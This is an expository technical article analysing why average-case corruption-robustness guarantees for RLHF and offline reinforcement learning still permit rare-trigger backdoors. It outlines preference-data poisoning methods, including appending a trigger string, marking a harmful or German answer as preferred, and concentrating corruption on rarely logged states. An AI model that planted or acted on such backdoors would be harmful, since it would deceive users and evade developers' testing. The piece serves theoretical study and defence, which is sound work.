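# Why average-case corruption-robustness guarantees still permit trigger backdoors

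## Corrupted preference data, expected-reward guarantees and triggers

Corruption robustness theory deals with machine learning from training data that someone has tampered with. A typical result is a proof that an algorithm loses only a limited amount of expected reward, however an adversary alters a small share of the examples. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wanted. Researchers have proved robustness results for algorithms that learn from human preferences, and these results are compatible with the finding that poisoned preference data can plant backdoors in language models.

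### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements in tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of post-training, which today also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score for the answer.

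The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability.

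Suppose the reward model scores A two points above B. If the label favours A, the penalty is about 0.13. Flipping that label raises the penalty to about 2.13 and makes the training step push the two scores roughly seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. This normally does little harm, because far more uncorrupted labels on similar pairs counteract it.

A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. In the last stage of RLHF, developers adjust the policy so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model, averaged over a set of prompts. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy can learn to produce answers that score well but that people don't like. Because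 the reward model grades the answers at this stage instead of a person, its mistakes can affect what the policy learns.

### Learning from a log

In reinforcement learning, a learner makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes a state, such as a patient's condition, and picks an action, such as a treatment. It then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state. The episode ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon, and the whole sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. An online learner can try actions and watch the results, but an offline learner must produce a good policy from a fixed log of what some earlier decision-maker did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical diagnosis and driving as cases where offline learning is attractive, because records are plentiful and experiments by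 a half-trained system could kill people. Each entry in their log holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An offline learner that doubts an entry cannot repeat the action to check it.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, combine this setting with preferences. Their log contains pairs of trajectories, each labeled with the one a person preferred. They apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each trajectory's total reward over its H steps. The simplest case is training a chatbot on single answers. As Lambert explains, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so H = 1. Longer conversations need a larger H.

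### What the adversary may change

Both groups define corruption in the same way. An adversary inspects all N clean examples and replaces up to εN of them with anything at all, where ε is the corruption fraction. The learner then receives the full set with the altered entries unmarked. Lambert puts the preference data for Tülu 3, a model with a fully open training recipe, at about a million pairs. With ε = 0.01, an adversary could rewrite about 10,000 of them, including both texts and labels. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) still uses this definition, applying it to data in which every pair of trajectories has a separate preference for each of several agents.

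The adversary in the theorems is stronger than most real ones. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator who writes prompts and chooses between two answers generated by the model. The adversary in the theorems can also write the answers, and can read everyone else's work before choosing what to corrupt. The definition covers honest errors too, so a tired annotator's wrong click counts toward the εN limit. The definition is deliberately broad because a bound that holds against the strong adversary also holds against all weaker ones.

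The adversary can corrupt only the training data, though, not the true rewards or the inputs later used to evaluate the policy.

### Reading a guarantee term by term

The inputs that a system meets in normal use follow some distribution. Call it the clean distribution, D. For a chatbot it is the mix of prompts that ordinary users send; for a longer task it is the mix of starting situations. The theorems measure damage by the suboptimality gap, which is a difference between two averages over D:

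suboptimality gap = expected reward of a comparison policy − expected reward of the learned policy

The comparison policy is often the best possible one, though Zhang and colleagues allow any policy. Both expectations use the true reward, which underlies people's honest preferences, so a bad policy will still have a large gap even if a poisoned reward model gives it excellent scores. If the comparison policy averages 0.90 and the learned policy averages 0.86, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.04.

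A typical guarantee then reads:

With probability at least 1 − δ, suboptimality gap ≤ A/√N + B·ε

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for logs that cover all the relevant situations well. The first term, A/√N, is the error from learning from a finite sample, and four times as many examples halve it. The second term, B·ε, is the error from tampering, and no amount of data reduces it if the adversary always controls the same share of the log. Mandal and colleagues assume that N is large enough for the first term not to matter, and state their main results in terms of ε. The factors A and B depend on the problem, and both grow with the horizon and when the log covers some situations thinly. Under weaker assumptions about the log, some theorems have √ε in place of ε, which makes the guarantee weaker. For example, when ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1.

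For example, with the invented values H = 1, A = 10, B = 5 and ε = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million examples, the gap is at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. If ε rises to 0.2, the second term alone reaches 1, the largest gap possible, so the bound no longer rules out any gap.

These algorithms are "robust" in the sense that the inequality holds for every set of edits the adversary could have made within the budget, so it covers worst-case corruption. The guarantee is average-case only with respect to inputs, because both terms in the gap are averages over D.

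In the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ", the probability refers to the random draw of the training data and any random choices inside the algorithm, such as the random split of the dataset that Mandal and colleagues use. Setting δ = 0.05 therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy behaves well on 95% of prompts. The clean examples are a random sample, and occasionally a sample is so unrepresentative that the proof fails for it. If a thousand laboratories each collected their own data, faced an adversary and trained a policy, one should expect at least 950 of the policies to satisfy the bound, with no guarantee for the rest.

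Once a laboratory has trained its policy, the policy either satisfies the bound or does not, and δ has no bearing on what happens on the next prompt. A more cautious user can choose a smaller δ, which loosens the bound only modestly. The constants in Zhang and colleagues' bound grow only with powers of log(1/δ), and lowering δ from one in twenty to one in ten thousand roughly triples that logarithm. But a smaller δ only gives greater confidence in the same statement about an average, and no value of δ makes it a statement about individual inputs.

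### Triggers and backdoors

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) includes experiments with a fairly harmless backdoor. The attack aims to produce a language model that writes English as usual until a certain string appears in the text, and then continues in German. The string is the trigger, an input pattern the attacker chooses to switch the model to the behaviour the attacker wants. The switch to German is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will pick a trigger that ordinary users hardly ever type.

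Those experiments plant the behaviour during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. An adversary with a corruption budget could try to get the same result through preference data. For example, they could corrupt 500 of 100,000 comparisons, so that ε = 0.005, by appending the string to each of the 500 prompts, replacing one of the two answers with a German one, and marking the German answer as better. The remaining 99,500 comparisons favour English answers to English prompts. A sufficiently flexible reward model can fit both groups by scoring German higher when the string is present and English higher when it is absent. The honest labels do little to counteract the false ones, as they normally would, because no honest annotator saw a prompt containing the string. Whether a given reward model learns this rule, and whether the policy then picks it up,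 depends on the model and the training procedure.

Rando and Tramèr use the same method for a more harmful purpose. Their annotator appends the word "SUDO" to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one, hoping that the word will later elicit harmful answers to any request. Backdoor poisoning is older than RLHF for chatbots. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first such attack was BadNets, from 2017. It added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class, and then assigned new images with the patch to it.

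Many attackers want something cruder. NIST uses the term "availability poisoning" for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance until it is useless. In one of its examples, attackers sent spam filled with long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. The spam filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block real messages. Users notice this, as does anyone who tracks the filter's accuracy, so NIST considers such attacks usually detectable with standard performance measures.

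A bound on the suboptimality gap limits the damage the saboteur of the spam filter can do, because that attacker wants to lower average performance and the bound caps how far it can fall. An attacker who uses a trigger has other aims. Rando and Tramèr list two for theirs: to implant the backdoor, and to keep the model's behaviour safe whenever the trigger is absent, so that nobody finds it. A small suboptimality gap doesn't hinder this attacker, since developers will release and people will use a model that does well on ordinary prompts.

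Suppose the theorem applies, the draw of the data was lucky, and the gap on the clean distribution is as small as guaranteed. What does that imply about the model's behaviour on an input that contains the trigger?

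## Why a bound on the average does not constrain rare inputs

If triggered inputs are rare enough in ordinary use, the guarantee implies nothing about how the policy behaves on them. We can prove this with little more than the definition of an average, by taking a good policy, making it behave badly on triggered inputs, and calculating how much the average changes.

### Spoiling a good policy

We start with single answers (H = 1) and rewards between 0 and 1. A learned policy has suboptimality gap g. T is the set of inputs that carry the trigger, and the trigger probability p is the chance that an input drawn from the clean distribution D belongs to T. A second policy copies the learned one on every input outside T and gives the worst possible answer on every input in T. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for reinforcement learning agents, defines a backdoored agent in this form.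 The agent follows a normally trained policy until the trigger appears, then switches to a policy whose objective is to lose the game.

Outside T the two policies earn the same reward. Inside T the spoiled policy loses at most 1 per input, because rewards cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Inputs in T make up a share p of the average, so

gap of the spoiled policy ≤ g + p

Suppose a theorem guarantees a gap of at most U. If g + p ≤ U, the spoiled policy also satisfies the guarantee, so someone who knows only that the guarantee holds cannot tell which of the two policies they have.

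The same reasoning works for classifiers, though this derivation does not come from the papers on corruption-robust reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies triggers that make a molecule classifier output a label the attacker chose. For such a classifier, the replacement argument implies that the error on clean data rises by at most the probability that a clean molecule carries the trigger and has a true label other than the attacker's. Molecules that already belong to the attacker's class add no error, so the rise can be smaller than p.

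In a task with H steps, one encounter with the trigger can ruin every later step. Let q be the probability that a run of the learned policy reaches T. If the original and spoiled policies start in the same state and use the same random numbers, they take the same actions and visit the same states until they first reach T. Runs that never reach T therefore earn the same total under both policies. A run that does reach T loses at most H, one unit for each step, so the gap rises by at most H·q. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) applies the same reasoning to one policy in two environments, where the policy's values differ only because of runs that leave the states the environments share.

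With H = 20 and q = 10⁻⁹, the added loss is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. Here q is the probability that a run contains the trigger. If the trigger instead appears with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step, q can be 20 times as large and the added loss can reach 4 × 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues average the gap over starting states, so a trigger that can appear only in the starting state adds at most H·p to the quantity they bound.

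### What the average does limit

An average can't protect any particular rare input, but it does limit how common bad answers are. Define the loss on an input as the best achievable expected reward there minus the policy's expected reward. This is never negative. If its average over D is at most U, Markov's inequality gives

probability that the loss is at least t ≤ U / t

For U = 0.05, at most 10% of inputs can lose half a point or more, and at most 5% can lose the full point. If more than 10% lost half a point or more, those inputs alone would push the average above 0.05.

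Markov's inequality requires losses that are never negative. If the comparison policy is not optimal, the learned policy may beat it on some inputs, and these negative losses can offset positive ones elsewhere. One can instead apply the inequality to the learned policy's shortfall from a perfect reward of 1. If the comparison policy averages 0.90 and the learned policy averages at most 0.05 less, the average shortfall is at most 0.15, so the learned policy can earn zero reward on at most 15% of inputs.

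The 5% figure can't be improved without further information, because a perfect policy that is changed to fail on any set of inputs with total probability 0.05 still has a gap of at most 0.05. The guarantee limits the total probability of the inputs where the policy fails, but not which inputs they are. An attacker with a trigger only needs the policy to fail on a tiny set of inputs that the attacker chooses.

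### A trigger that occurs once in a billion prompts

Suppose a laboratory has a guarantee of U = 0.05 for a chatbot whose policy has a gap of 0.04. The trigger is a string that appears in one ordinary prompt in a billion, so p = 10⁻⁹. Spoiling the policy on that string raises the gap to at most 0.040000001, which is still below U.

Testing on ordinary prompts is unlikely to reveal the difference. The chance that a million independent prompts include the trigger at least once is

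1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. A 95% chance of seeing it once would take about three billion prompts. Measuring the average more carefully doesn't help either, because with a million prompts the standard error of the measured reward can be as large as 0.0005, half a million times the effect of the backdoor.

p must include every input that activates the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes them as dormant during normal testing, but near-variants of a trigger can also activate one. If a thousand variants of the string work, each with probability 10⁻⁹, p rises to as much as 10⁻⁶. A million test prompts would then have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The added loss is still at most one millionth, so the guarantee of 0.05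 still holds comfortably.

Now let the attacker type the prompts. Every prompt contains the trigger, every answer is the worst possible, and the loss is total. To see what the guarantee implies here, split the average over D into its two parts:

average loss = p × (average loss on triggered inputs) + (1 − p) × (average loss on the rest)

Neither part can be negative, so the average loss on triggered inputs is at most U/p. In the example, this bound is 0.05 / 10⁻⁹, or 50 million, although the largest possible loss is 1. The guarantee would restrict the average loss on triggered inputs only if they made up more than 5% of ordinary traffic, and no attacker who wants to stay hidden would pick such a common trigger.

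A tight enough bound on the average would close the gap in principle. To keep the loss on triggered inputs below 0.1, the laboratory would need U = 10⁻¹⁰. If the tampering term is 5ε, as in the earlier invented example, the corruption fraction must be below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is less than one altered example in 50 billion. For a dataset of a million comparisons, the laboratory would have to assume that none had been altered.

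When p = 0, spoiling the policy on the trigger does not change the gap, so even a proof that the gap is zero would permit the backdoor. Dividing by p is then undefined, and ordinary test prompts will never contain the trigger. This can happen if the attacker uses a character that ordinary users never type. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies classifiers that agree with the truth with probability 1 on clean data but give arbitrary labels on sets of inputs outside it.

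### Who moves first

A guarantee about corrupted data also depends on whether the adversary chooses the corruption before or after learning which input the model will receive. Suppose a chatbot receives one of 100 equally likely prompts, and the corruption budget is just enough to ruin the answer to any one of them. The average loss is 0.01 if the adversary must corrupt the data before seeing the prompt, but 1 if the adversary sees the prompt first and can ruin the answer every time.

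Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, prove that real learning problems can behave this way. Their inputs lie on two circles, one above the other, with a different label on each, and the learner separates them with a flat plane through the point midway between the circles. To get a chosen point misclassified, the adversary flips the labels in a short arc around it and in the opposite arc on the other circle. A plane tilted steeply enough to cut off both arcs then fits the poisoned data perfectly. If the adversary may change 3% of the examples, the two arcs contain about 2% of the inputs, so the resulting classifier is right about 98% of the time. But the adversary can centre the arc on any point, and when it knows the target before poisoning the data, the average loss on the target approaches 1. The result covers learners whose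 error without an attack shrinks to zero as data accumulate, which excludes learners that escape the attack by ignoring their data.

The table lists five guarantees that differ in what they average over and what they take the worst case over. "Max" means the worst case, "corruption" means any change to the training data within the budget, and "mean" is an average over D.

| Guarantee | Quantity it keeps small | Other guarantees that imply it |
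|---|---|---|
| Average-case | max over corruptions of the mean loss | targeted average; all inputs |
| Targeted average | mean of the max loss over corruptions at each input | all inputs |
| Per-input | max loss over corruptions at one given input | all inputs |
| All inputs | max loss over corruptions and inputs | the same per-input bound at every input |
| Triggered average | max over corruptions of the mean loss after adding a trigger to each input | all inputs; the same per-input bound at every triggered input |

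If the targeted average is small, the average-case loss is also small, because an adversary who can tailor the corruption to each input can also use the same corruption for all of them. The example with 100 prompts shows that the converse is false. A per-input guarantee for one prompt does not bound the loss on any other prompt.

The targeted average still permits a trigger backdoor. If no allowed corruption can affect a learner's predictions outside T, but some corruption can ruin them everywhere inside T, the learner's targeted average is at most p. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) accept this limit in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* and seek only a learner that is right on most inputs. They show that when some classifier in the class labels the clean data perfectly, the smallest achievable error is proportional to the corruption fraction times the VC dimension,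 a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Their learner also reports how many training examples an adversary could replace without changing a given prediction. That number is useful for all but a small fraction of inputs, but it may be zero for the rest, and an attacker can place the trigger among them.

Protecting a particular triggered input requires a per-input guarantee that covers it. Most such guarantees promise stability, meaning that corruption could not have changed the output. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that a classifier that always answers "negative" is perfectly stable and often wrong. Their learner gives a corruption fraction with every prediction, and the prediction is guaranteed correct up to that fraction, provided that the true rule belongs to the class of classifiers under consideration.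 The guarantee covers all inputs, including ones that D never produces, but the learner may abstain. Blum and Saless (2024) observe in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* that it must abstain wherever two classifiers in the class disagree even though both fit the training data perfectly. A very flexible class contains such a pair for almost any new input, so the learner almost always abstains and the guarantee becomes vacuous.

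The triggered average is the natural measure of a backdoor's success. Manoj and Blum use a version of it that adds the trigger to inputs outside the attacker's target class and counts how many the classifier then assigns to that class. Neither the average-case guarantee nor the targeted average constrains this number, because adding a trigger to an ordinary input produces a different input, which may have probability zero under D. The triggered average does not constrain ordinary performance either, and a low value for one trigger is no evidence about another. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would therefore need a bound for every trigger the attacker might choose. Bounds on the worst-performing fraction of ordinary inputs are stronger than plain averages, but if that fraction is much larger than p, they still average the trigger's effect over many other inputs.

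### What averages are good for

Average-case guarantees address the older problem of malicious noise, whose theory Balcan and colleagues trace to Valiant in 1985. They note that the adversary in this tradition aims only to raise the overall error rate. The average is the right quantity to bound against such an adversary, like the saboteur of the spam filter. The bound also limits the harm an attacker can do to a large group of users. With U = 0.05, a group that sends 20% of the prompts can lose at most a quarter of a point on average.

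Honest labeling mistakes and malicious labels count toward the same corruption budget, so a laboratory doesn't need to tell them apart. The average also describes what most users will experience. If prompts in deployment come from D, a backdoor with p = 10⁻⁹ will spoil about one answer in a billion, and far higher error rates are acceptable in many products.

Even then, the reward scale has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the worst answer does a million times as much harm as an unhelpful one. On a scale from 0 to 1 covering both, an unhelpful answer loses only one millionth of a point, so a chatbot that was unhelpful on every prompt would easily satisfy a bound of 0.05. A scale that leaves out the worst answer makes the bound more informative about ordinary quality, but it counts that answer as no worse than an ordinary bad one.

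The argument for averages fails when an attacker supplies the inputs. D describes ordinary users' prompts, but the attacker's prompts follow another distribution, in which the trigger can have probability 1. *PolicyGuard* describes a version of this for games, where the trigger is a particular action by an opposing agent. The positions that follow may rarely occur in normal play, but an opponent who knows the trigger can cause them at will.

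*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoored function as one that differs from the original on the trigger, but on at most a small fraction of inputs drawn from D. The function's average behaviour therefore looks normal by definition. In the paper's game, a defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is a backdoor trigger. The trigger is drawn at random from D, because an attacker free to choose it could too easily insert a backdoor that no defender can detect. The random draw makes a mathematical theory of defence possible, but a real attacker who poisons preference data chooses the trigger.

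### Permitting a backdoor and learning one

Nobody trained the spoiled policy, but its existence shows that a model can have a backdoor even when the gap is below 0.05. The replacement argument does not settle whether an algorithm with such a guarantee will learn a backdoor from poisoned data.

A trigger backdoor requires a model that can behave differently on triggered inputs. Suppose a medical policy has one adjustable number, the blood pressure above which it recommends treatment. An adversary may be able to shift that number, but doing so also changes the treatment of ordinary patients. A policy that failed only for patients whose records contain a certain code word would satisfy the bound on the average, but no choice of threshold produces it. Manoj and Blum formalise a model's capacity for such extra behaviour.

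The proof of a guarantee may also establish more than the guarantee itself. When the log covers all relevant situations well, Zhang and colleagues prove their bound on the average by first bounding the estimation error at every state and action. A reader may therefore be able to rule out the spoiled policy using the whole proof and its assumptions, but not using the final inequality alone.

The adversary also needs edits within the budget that make the learning rule select the backdoored model over others. Manoj and Blum prove that minimising training error leads to this choice in some settings. They also describe a setting in which a more constrained learner cannot fit the data once it contains enough poisoned examples, and this failure reveals the attack.

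Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that good average performance does not indicate safety against attacks on chosen inputs. They tested several kinds of model on real data and found that models with high ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, could be more vulnerable to these attacks. Two standard techniques against overfitting did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit their training data more closely, which makes it easier for an adversary to change the prediction at one point. Their attacks targeted ordinary inputs without triggers, so the results are evidence about how easily such models learn isolated exceptions, but only indirect evidence about backdoors.

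## Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning: corruption concentrated on the least-sampled case

A corruption budget is a share of the whole log, but the adversary doesn't have to spread it evenly. Zhang and colleagues study an adversary that concentrates all of it on a situation the log rarely records. The simplest setting is a table with S rows for states and A columns for actions, where each log entry belongs to one of the SA cells. Let f be the share of the clean log that belongs to a given cell or state.

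Suppose a log has 100,000 entries, 0.2% of them are visits to a certain state, and an adversary may replace a fraction ε = 1% of the log. The state has 200 clean entries, and the adversary can replace 1,000 entries. If it rewrites 1,000 entries from elsewhere in the log as visits to this state, the state ends up with 1,200 entries, about 83% of them false. In general, the false share is ε/(ε + f), where f is the state's share of the clean log. The adversary can also overwrite the 200 clean entries first and then add 800 false ones, which makes every entry at that state false. Robust statistics usually requires a majority of clean data, but this state has none, even though 99% of the log is clean. A trigger that never occurs in the clean log is the extreme case, with f = 0.

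### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Zhang and colleagues turn this attack into a lower bound. For every learning algorithm, there is some problem on which corruption reduces the learned policy's return by at least a constant times dHε, where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. In the tabular case, d = SA. The cells' shares of the log sum to 1, so some cell holds at most 1/(SA) of the log, and the adversary attacks that cell.

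With 50 states, 4 actions, a million entries and ε = 0.1%, the rarest of the 200 cells has at most 5,000 entries, and the adversary can alter 1,000. There are two possible worlds, and in both, another cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. The rarest cell never gives a reward in the first world but gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 in the second, where about 1,000 of its 5,000 entries therefore show a reward. The adversary changes all of those to zero, so the two logs look the same. A learner that treats the log as accurate picks the other cell and loses 0.1 per step in the second world, while one that assumes tampering picks the rarest cell and loses 0.1 per step in the first. Choosing between the two cells at random loses 0.05 per step in each world, and no strategy does better in both. The construction lets the policy stay at its chosen cell for most of the episode, so the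 loss adds up over the steps, which gives the factor H.

The result holds even if the learner chooses in advance how often to sample each cell, and even if the adversary can alter only rewards. It differs from standard results on estimating a mean from corrupted data, where the error need not grow with the dimension. Here the learner must estimate 200 separate means, and the adversary can concentrate on one of them, raising its contamination from 0.1% to 20%.

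This loss shows up in the average because a good policy would visit the cell in every episode, even though the cell is rare in the log. But an ordinary run hardly ever reaches a trigger state, and the policy cannot seek it out, so by the replacement argument the same attack on such a state would leave the suboptimality gap almost unchanged.

### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues analyse an algorithm that assumes a linear decision process. Each pair of state and action is described by a known feature vector of d numbers, and both the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those numbers. The value of an action, which is the expected total reward from now until the end of the episode, is then a weighted sum of its features. In a table, each cell has its own feature, so the weights are the values of the cells.

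The algorithm finds the weights by working backwards from the last step:

1. Split the log at random into H parts, one for each step, and set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. For each entry in the current part, add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state. This sum is the target.
3. Fit weights to the targets by robust regression, a procedure whose error stays limited when a share ε of its data is false.
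4. Score each action by its weighted sum of features, minus a penalty if the data about it are thin. Clip the score so that it lies between zero and the number of steps left.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest score, take that score as the state's value, and move to the step before.

An error at a late step enters the targets for earlier steps, so the bounds grow with H. The random split makes the proof tighter because the values in the targets are then estimated from different entries than the ones used in the fit. Zhang and colleagues say that practical versions can omit the split.

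### Full coverage, and when the bound is empty

The first upper bound needs no penalty, but it requires a log that covers everything. The measure of coverage is ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the clean log, where φ is the feature vector. This is easiest to see in a table, where the matrix is diagonal and has the cells' shares on its diagonal. So ξ is the share of the rarest cell. The part of the bound due to tampering is a constant times

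(σ + H) · H² · ε/ξ

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Once ε exceeds ξ, this is larger than H, the largest gap possible (taking the constant to be at least 1). The bound has to fail at about this point, because the adversary can then replace every entry in the rarest cell. With general features it can corrupt all the data along the direction that the log covers worst. For the state with 0.2% of the log, ξ is at most 0.002 and ε/ξ is at least 5.

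One badly estimated state-action pair is enough to make the bound uninformative for the whole policy, including the common states, because the proof multiplies the largest estimation error over all states and actions by 2H. The condition is harder to meet with more features. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so ξ cannot exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features. With a thousand features, the theorem is uninformative for any ε above 0.1%. If a trigger has its own feature and never occurs in the clean log, ξ is zero and the theorem does not apply. When ε is well below ξ, however, the same maximum limits the error at every input, which becomes important for learning from preferences.

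### Two arms and one log

Real logs seldom have full coverage. Zhang and colleagues prove that when coverage is incomplete, no algorithm can do well on both clean and corrupted logs without information about which kind it has. Their example is a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one decision between two actions, called arms.

Let arm 1 make up a share f = ε of the log. With ε = 1% and 10,000 entries, that is about 100 entries. All of them show a reward of 1, and arm 2 shows an average of 0.5 over the other 9,900. If the log is clean, arm 1 always pays and is clearly the better choice. But the same log can come from a world in which arm 1 never pays and the adversary has changed all 100 zeros to ones. An algorithm whose error vanishes on clean data has to pick arm 1, and in the second world this costs it 0.5. More data do not help. (The number of entries for arm 1 varies by chance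 and can exceed the budget, so the theorem claims the loss only with probability at least 1/4.)

An algorithm that is given ε can protect itself by disregarding any arm whose data the adversary could have rewritten completely. It would then pick arm 2, giving up 0.5 if arm 1 is actually better.

This example becomes a backdoor when it is placed inside a rare state. Suppose a medical log contains a code word in 1% of records, and the adversary rewrites all of those records to favour a harmful treatment. The training data then contain no uncorrupted evidence about what to do when the code word appears. If the code word is very rare among ordinary patients after deployment, the average loss hardly changes.

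### Partial coverage and the pessimism penalty

The second upper bound requires the log to cover only what a comparison policy does. The relative condition number, κ, measures this coverage. In a table, κ is the largest ratio, over all cells, of the comparison policy's visit frequency to the log's. If κ = 2, the policy visits no cell more than twice as often as the log does. The bound on the part of the gap due to tampering is of order H²d√(κε) if the reward noise is no larger than H.

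In the bandit, the policy that always chooses arm 1 has κ = 1/ε, so κε = 1 and the bound gives no guarantee relative to that policy. The policy that always chooses arm 2 has κ just above 1. The algorithm therefore performs nearly as well as any policy the log covers well.

To get this result the algorithm has to be pessimistic, which means that it subtracts a penalty Γ large enough to make each score a lower bound on the action's value. For a table and a log so large that sampling error vanishes, the published formula reduces to

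Γ = √c · (σ + H + 2H√d) · √( ε / (0.6 · (m + ε)) )

where m is the cell's share of the corrupted log. The paper leaves c, a constant from the robust regression, unspecified; the calculations below take it to be 1.

The paper does not analyze this penalty for a cell rarer than ε. The adversary can add at most a share ε of entries to such a cell, so m is below 2ε and the last square root is above 0.74. The factor in front is at least H(1 + 2√d), which is 3H even with a single feature. The penalty therefore exceeds 2.2H whatever the adversary does, and with 200 cells it exceeds 21H. No action can be worth more than H, so every action in a state whose total share is below ε gets a negative score, which the algorithm clips to zero. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest score, but these actions are all tied, and the theorem does not constrain which one it picks.

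This calculation assumes that the regression returns a weight vector with norm at most H√d, the bound the paper proves for the true weights. The proof needs a similar bound on the fitted weights, but the stated conditions on the regression do not impose one. Without it, the fitted value at a rare cell could exceed the penalty, and the adversary's action could score higher than every other action.

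A large penalty at a rare cell is also reasonable. If the adversary can rewrite all the evidence about an action, the only safe lower bound on its value is zero. Zhang and colleagues compare their penalty with an older one. In the tabular case, ignoring constants, theirs is H√(ε/f) and the older one is Hε/f. At f = 4% and ε = 1%, they are 0.5H and 0.25H, so the older penalty is tighter. At f = 0.1% and the same ε, they are about 3.2H and 10H. Both equal H at f = ε and exceed it at smaller f.

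The guarantee still holds because the proof averages the penalties over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits. The gap is at most twice the sum of these averages over the H steps. A penalty of 21H at a state that this policy reaches once in a billion runs adds almost nothing to that sum. For example, with H = 1, ten cells, noiseless rewards, κ = 2 and ε equal to one in a million, the guaranteed gap is about 0.15, but every action whose cell holds less than about 0.009% of the log has a penalty above 1. So the theorem can give a useful guarantee for ordinary use without constraining behaviour in a rare state.

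If the algorithm breaks ties by a fixed rule, the poisoned entries do not affect its choice in the rare state, so the attacker does not control that choice. A designer could make the rule a safe default, such as referring the patient to a doctor. But this protection depends on the large constants, which make the algorithm hardly usable. At ε = 1% and twelve or more cells, the penalty exceeds H at every cell, however common, so the log has no effect on the policy anywhere.

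Anyone who wanted a working policy would shrink the penalty, which can let the attacker control the policy's choice in the rare state again. Without the constants and the dimension factor, the penalty is H√(ε/(m + ε)), and this example uses H = 1. A rare state has a good action that always gives a reward of 1 and a bad one that always gives 0, each with 0.1% of the log. The attacker uses its 1% to add false entries in which the bad action gives a reward of 1. The bad action then has an average reward of 0.91 and a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.22. The good action has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.95, for a score of 0.05. The policy picks the bad action because the false entries both raised its average reward and lowered its penalty for scarce data.

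### General function classes

Linear features describe neural networks poorly. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) allows any class of value functions that meets certain conditions. It also measures corruption differently, as the total amount ζ by which the adversary shifts the expected targets across n runs of H steps. A corrupted share ε corresponds to ζ = εnH. The adversary changes rewards and next states while the data are being collected, so in a one-step task it cannot add a trigger to an input and can only falsify the rewards on inputs that already contain one.

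Their algorithm gives an entry less weight in the regression if two candidate functions can disagree strongly there relative to their disagreement over the whole log. This ratio depends on the weights of the other entries, so the algorithm recomputes the weights until they settle. This weighting improves the part of the gap due to tampering from a square-root dependence on corruption to a linear one. In the linear case, that part is of order dζ/n, which matches their lower bound.

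The weighting helps less against a trigger that shares no features with ordinary inputs. All entries for the same state and action have the same ratio, so they get the same weight, and reducing their weights equally doesn't change their average. A large batch of identical poisoned entries also stops counting as unusual.

Ye and colleagues bound the expected loss from any given starting state, including one that carries a trigger, and not just the average over starting states. However, the final form of their theorem depends on a strong condition. For any two functions in the class, the average squared difference over the log must be at least C times the largest squared difference anywhere. The tampering term is of order ζ/(nC). Suppose the class contains two functions that differ by 1 on triggered inputs and agree everywhere else, as it would for a network flexible enough to treat the trigger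 separately. If triggered inputs make up a share f of the log, C can be at most f, and for H = 1 the tampering term is at least of order ε/f. The bound is therefore uninformative for a trigger rarer than ε, which is the same threshold as in the linear case, though this calculation is not in the paper. If the trigger is absent from the log, C is zero and the condition fails.

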